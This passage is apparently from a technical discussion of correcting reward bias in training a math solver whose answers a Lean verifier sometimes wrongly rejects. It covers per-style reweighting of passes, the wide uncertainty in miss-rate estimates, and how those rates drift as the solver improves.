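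A single overall rate also leaves the bias between styles in place. Removing it would mean making a pass worth 1/0.9 = 1.11 for algebra and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for geometry, which requires classifying the solutions and estimating a separate rate for each style. Those estimates need many graded solutions. In the earlier sample of 300, a subject with an observed rate of 20% had an interval of 7% to 44%, so the right value for a pass could be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.79. The rates also change as the model learns. In Lin and colleagues' system, Lean missed a larger share of the right answers when the solver was stronger, so experts would have to keep grading new solutions throughout training.
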